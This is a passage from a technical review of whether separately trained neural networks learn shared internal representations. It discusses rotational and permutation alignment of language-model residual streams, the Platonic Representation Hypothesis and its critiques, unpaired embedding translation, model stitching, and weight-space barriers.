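Rotational symmetry determines which differences between two models can be ignored, but not whether the remaining differences are small. John Sweeney's *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* proves that the right rotation cannot be found from the models' outputs alone, because all rotated copies of a model have the same outputs, yet each copy needs a different rotation to match another model.

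*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a result that gives the second premise some theoretical support in a much simpler setting, deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Among the solutions with the lowest possible loss, those that stochastic gradient descent favours agree with each other up to a rotation, although most do not. For transformers trained with Adam, the premise has to be tested by experiment.

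### Fitting maps between separate training runs

Small image classifiers that differ only in their random seed learn similar representations, up to a rotation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares such networks on CIFAR-10. The average correlation between same-numbered coordinates was 0.005 before alignment and 0.902 after a rotation, which the study fitted on half of the test images and evaluated on the other half. For CIFAR-100, the correlation after rotation was about 0.81. However, classifiers are an easy case because, by the end of training, the representations of each class's images tend to cluster around one point, and these points tend to form a regular, symmetrical arrangement. A rotation can always align two such arrangements.

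For language models, Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained versions of Pythia-160M at the layer before the output. They measured the average distance between matched vectors as a fraction of the largest distance in the space:

| Models | Permutation | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

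For Pythia, the rotation with a shift and a common scale achieved 78 per cent of the improvement that a linear map made over a permutation. So if these two models share a representation up to a linear map, they nearly share it up to a rotation. It is less clear how much they share at all, because the researchers measured the errors on the same activations they used for fitting, and a few outlying vectors can greatly increase the largest distance and so reduce the reported error.

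Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B is harder to pass. It fits a single map for layers 7, 14 and 21 together, as the symmetry requires, using 70,656 activation vectors, and tests it on as many new ones:

| Map | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| None (same-numbered coordinates) | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Regularised linear map | 0.467 |

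R² is the proportion of variance that a map predicts. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

The negative R² values are less dramatic than they look, because unrelated coordinates score −1 here, not 0. Sweeney first rescaled every coordinate to variance 1, so if a permutation pairs coordinates whose average correlation is r, the expected squared error is 2 − 2r and R² = 2r − 1. By this formula, the coordinates paired by the signed permutation had an average correlation of about 0.14, compared with 0.01 for same-numbered coordinates.

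The same effect puts the rotation at a disadvantage. When a prediction is uncertain, shrinking it towards the average reduces the expected error, which a linear map can do but a rotation can't. For a rotation, R² = 2t − 1, where t takes the place of the correlation, so t is about 0.57. Multiplying all the rotation's predictions by t would raise R² to t², or 0.33 (by our calculation, assuming equal total variance in both models). A rotation with a common scale thus explains about 70 per cent of the variance that a linear map explains, and the linear map itself explains less than half of the total.

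Rescaling the coordinates also makes the test stricter than the second premise, because even an exactly rotated copy of a model can score below 1. Suppose a stream has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and we rotate it by 45 degrees. The new coordinates each have variance 5, and the correlation between them is 0.8 in absolute value. After rescaling, no rotation turns the uncorrelated pair into the correlated one, and the best R² is 0.79.

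Without rescaling, though, a few coordinates could decide the result. If one of 1,536 coordinates has variance 10,000 and the others have variance 1, a map that predicts only the large one has an R² of 0.87. After rescaling, predicting that coordinate perfectly adds less than 0.001 to R². Neither version accounts for how much the later layers use each coordinate. Weighting the errors by their effect on the output, as Thrash and colleagues do when they prune the stream, would come closer to doing so.

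In all the pairs that Sweeney tested, few individual coordinates kept the same partner and sign across kinds of text:

| Pair of models | Stable coordinates | Share of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 of 896 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 of 1,536 | 1.0% |
| Two TinyLlama pretraining runs | 10 of 2,048 | 0.5% |

An intervention confirmed that these few matches are real, though matched coordinates have only weakly similar effects in the two models. Sweeney increased a coordinate in one model by eight standard deviations, changed its partner in the other model by the same amount with the fitted sign, and compared the effects on the next-token scores. For the ten stable pairs with opposite signs in the 0.5-billion-parameter models, the average correlation between the effects was 0.185. It was −0.010 with the wrong sign and 0.022 with a random coordinate.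 Spreading the change over all coordinates according to a fitted rotation gave 0.209.

These models therefore do not share internal representations up to a permutation. A rotation aligns the representations fairly well for some pairs of models that differ only in their random seeds, but poorly for the two generations of Qwen.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. They argue, without relying on weight symmetries, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that deep networks favour simple solutions.

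They also give a mathematical example. A model learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. In an idealised world, the dot product of their vectors becomes

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities are the same for images and captions. An image model and a text model then have the same table of dot products, apart from the constant, which centring removes. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation (after adding zeros if one space is narrower). So the theory predicts sharing up to a rotation.

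The main experiments by Huh and colleagues test only whether models agree about which items are neighbours. For each item, they list the k nearest neighbours in each of two models and compute the proportion that the two lists share. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of this proportion over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike. On images and captions from Wikipedia, better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

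Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which model size can inflate such scores. Wide models look more alike when there are few examples, and deep models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. Their correction shuffles the captions many times and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layers. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

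(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 images and captions. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the ability of the language model:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

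The measures that allow a rotation lost much of their trend, though some of it remained (0.45 and 0.39). Agreement on which inputs are neighbours kept its trend. Gröger and colleagues also found that the distances between neighbours did not match across models. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only in which inputs are close to each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that comparing CKA with neighbour lists changes two things at once. CKA uses the whole space and the size of similarities, while neighbour lists use small regions and only the order of distances. We can't tell from this contrast alone which difference explains the result.

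Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and both models may choose it for lack of alternatives. With millions of images, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The researchers tested the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA with larger and larger collections:

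| Collection | Score for 10 neighbours | Score for 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 images and captions | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million images and captions | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that exceeding chance does not show that the representations are the same, because identical representations would agree at every scale. When they set the neighbourhood to 1 per cent of all items, so that it grew with the collection, the agreement was stable. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. The tendency for better language models to show more agreement also levelled off for recent models.

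However, for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, neighbour agreement remained stable as the collection grew. The criticism therefore weakens the claim about images and text much more than the claim about two language models. There is good evidence that language models share neighbourhood structure, though models of the same kind often share training data too.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that any similarity score depends on the input data as well as the models, and that researchers don't agree on what the shared representation would be. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough for two models to represent the same things, since both may have picked up the same spurious correlation.

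### Translating embeddings without matching texts

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their vectors without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for use in search. Their method, vec2vec, learns from the vectors of one million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. It trains a network to meet several goals at once:

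- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector to the other model's space and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between passages.

The translation is nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that the models share representations up to a linear map, although the last goal favours maps that act like rotations. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same task with linear transformations.

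Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one model's space into another's and looked for the closest of 8,192 real vectors there. In tests on questions and Wikipedia passages, the closest vector belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. But three of the five models (GTE, E5 and Stella) use BERT as their backbone, and between these the closest vector was right at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. These three most likely started from the same BERT weights and kept BERT's coordinates, as fine-tuned models usually do. The 14 pairs with different backbones are better evidence, and their accuracy was also between 82 and 100 per cent.

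The reported cosine similarities, by contrast, are weak evidence of accurate translation. Vectors translated from the model Granite to GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to their targets. A matching method that found essentially none of the right passages still reached 0.85, because all vectors in GTE's space point in similar directions.

Accuracy also depended on the type of text. It remained high for most pairs on tweets, but on medical records it ranged from 1 to 60 per cent in twelve pairs with different backbones, even though the cosine similarities barely changed. Medical records resemble one another, so finding the right one requires fine distinctions. The translation seems to preserve the broad arrangement of topics better than the detail within a topic, as Koepke and colleagues also found for images and text. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best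 of several attempts.

Translation without paired examples can fail even when the two spaces match. If both models placed four passages at the corners of a square, a quarter turn would map the square onto itself, so no method could determine which corners corresponded without pairs. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues more generally that success also depends on whether each space alone contains enough information to identify the correspondence.

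These experiments also concern the final vectors of models trained specifically to place similar texts close together, so they do not show whether the residual streams of ordinary language models are as easy to translate. Rotations have worked between separately trained models of different languages, which suggests that some residual streams can be aligned well when matching texts are available.

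### Stitching models together

Stitching tests whether one model can use another's representation. The first layers of model 1 feed into a small trainable layer, which feeds into the later layers of model 2. If the combined model performs well, the two representations are compatible up to the kind of map the trainable layer allows, usually a linear map with a shift.

Huh and colleagues review the main results. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together convolutional networks trained on different image collections and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Later work connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined model could describe images and answer questions about them. Moschella and colleagues connected models without a trainable layer. They represented each text by its similarities to a fixed set of reference texts,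 and these similarities don't change when the representation space is rotated. An encoder trained on English then worked with a decoder trained on French. This is a stricter test than ordinary stitching because it allows the two models' representations to differ by a rotation but not by an arbitrary linear map.

The two networks for comparing bits show that ordinary stitching can be misleading. Their hidden layers have only the answer in common, but a linear map that sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ + h₂, 0) connects the hidden layer of network 1 to the output of network 2 without error. Stitching in the other direction also works, with the map to (h₁ − 2h₂, 0). A successful stitch shows that the first model's activations contain the information needed for the second model's output, in a form the map can extract, but not that the two models represent the input in the same way.

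For a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a linear stitching layer has about 16.8 million parameters. Training them on the task can teach the combined model things that its two halves did not share, much as learned matching can when it lowers a loss barrier. A good control would stitch model 2 to a model with random weights.

### Features that recur across seeds

A finer question is whether two models learn the same individual features, such as a direction that responds to a particular topic. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), Li and colleagues were probably the first to ask this directly, in 2016, when they tried to match the neurons of separately trained convolutional networks. Some neurons matched and others did not, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also describes the one-to-one matches in such networks as partial. Later work found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond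 to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

Features in a transformer's residual stream need not lie along the coordinate axes, so one has to find their directions before comparing them across models. Nelson and colleagues applied independent component analysis to each model separately. This method rotates and rescales a model's activations so that the new coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. If both models had the same independent features, their new coordinates would differ only in order and sign.

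For the two Pythia-160M models, the analysis reduced the error from 0.219 with an ordinary permutation to 0.202. A rotation fitted to both models at once reached 0.150, so the analysis achieved 25 per cent of the improvement possible with a rotation. For the two ResNet-18 models, it achieved 40 per cent. Some directions therefore stand out in the same way in both models of a pair, but the analysis could not recover most of the correspondence between the language models.

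Sparse autoencoders are the more common tool for finding features in language models, but autoencoders trained with different seeds can find different features. Sweeney, citing work by Paulo and Belrose, notes that this can happen because of the optimisation, the order of the data, or one autoencoder splitting a feature into several. An apparent difference between two models' features may therefore come from the autoencoders. McCann's experiment with copies of Pythia-70m avoids this problem by using one autoencoder for several models. The autoencoder worked across them after a rotation, which is evidence that models trained with different seeds share features.

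### Does the convergence extend to weights?

Huh and colleagues suggest that models with the same architecture often converge to the same basin of weights, up to permutations. Li and Shen interpret their low-loss paths between pretrained transformers as a sign that the convergence of representations extends to the weights.

Their evidence covers a much narrower range of models than the hypothesis does, because averaging weights requires matching architectures. The Pythia pairs also share their training text, apart from duplicates. The OLMo-7B pair is an exception to any general convergence, because its barrier remained high.

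A low barrier is also an indirect measure of shared representations. Like the mixed Pythia-1B model, the mixed Pythia-410M model was much less accurate on SciQ than an original model, scoring 60.0 after Li and Shen's two-sided matching compared with 81.5. If the two models had represented the same knowledge in the same way, averaging them should have preserved more of it.

Conversely, models can share representations and still have a barrier between them. For example, every layer of two transformers could read the same vectors from the residual stream and write the same vectors to it, even though one model compares two bits with network 1 and the other with network 2. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives a network that outputs −0.25 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). Reordering the hidden units before averaging only moves this error to (1, 0).

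Barriers and shared representations therefore have to be measured separately. One could easily test for shared representations in the pairs that Li and Shen aligned by applying the learned rotation to one model's residual stream and measuring how well the result predicts the other's. The test should use text unlike the WikiText articles on which they trained the alignment.
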